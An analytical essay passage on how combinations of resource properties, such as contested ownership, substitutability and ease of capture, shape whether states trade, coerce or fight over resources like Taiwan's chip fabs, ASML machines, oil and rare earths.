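Counting the properties that make conflict over a resource more likely would not predict that China has a military dispute over Taiwan but none over ASML's factory in the Netherlands, because the totals are too close. On a rough count, TSMC's fabs in Taiwan have eight of the nine properties, and the exception is that they are very hard to capture and use. ASML's factory has seven, the same ones except contested ownership.

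Average effects can also mislead in the evidence on oil. Kikuta found that giant oil discoveries raised the yearly risk of a militarized dispute by nearly 12 percentage points in disputable territory and by about zero elsewhere. If a fifth of discoveries were in disputable territory, the average effect would be a little over 2 points, which would greatly understate the added risk there and overstate it everywhere else.

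The same property can have opposite effects on conflict in different settings. Le Billon cites research in which oil raised the risk of civil war in weak states but lowered it in strong ones. Lujala (2009), in *Deadly Combat over Natural Resources*, found that civil wars were deadliest when separatists fought in regions that produced oil or gas, but less deadly than usual when the production was elsewhere in the country. The effect disappeared when Lujala looked only at whether a country had these resources. These results come from civil wars, so the numbers don't apply to disputes between governments, but they show that a country-level measure can hide opposite effects.

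Theory also gives a reason to expect combinations of properties to matter. According to the international relations website E-IR, the political scientists Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr argued that war requires both opportunity and willingness. A state that badly wants a resource won't fight for it if force can't secure it, and a state that could easily seize one has no reason to if it can buy the same thing cheaply.

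### Which combinations lead to trade, coercion or war?

Countries are likely to trade for a resource when it has several independent sellers, tolerable substitutes and no serious dispute over ownership. Most oil meets these conditions most of the time. So do older AI chips, which many companies own and which are useful but don't give anyone a decisive lead. Military value alone doesn't rule out trade, since armies buy fuel and ordinary computers on open markets.

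Coercion short of war becomes likely when one supplier, or a group acting together, controls something that buyers can't soon replace and would gain little by seizing. This is true of rare earth processing, ASML's machines and rented access to the best chips. The supplier can cause harm by refusing to sell, and the buyer is more likely to retaliate with its own restrictions, as China did with rare earths, than to invade. The buyer may also smuggle, stockpile or build a replacement. It can hold out longer if the resource can be stored, and it has more reason to expect its dependence to end if supply can be expanded.

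The risk of war is greatest when a resource of high military value is in contested territory, the state that wants it expects to lose access, and its leaders believe that force will work sooner than any alternative. Japan had no legal claim to the Dutch East Indies in 1941, but the other conditions were present, and it refused to give up its empire. War can therefore happen without a disputed claim, although such a claim gives a state a reason to fight even when the resource alone would not be worth a war.

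Taiwan's fabs are highly valuable, their ownership is contested, and because of American controls, China expects to be denied chips. But China would not get working fabs by force, so one condition for conflict is missing. This protects Taiwan substantially as long as Chinese leaders want compute for themselves, but much less if they only want to stop the United States from getting chips.
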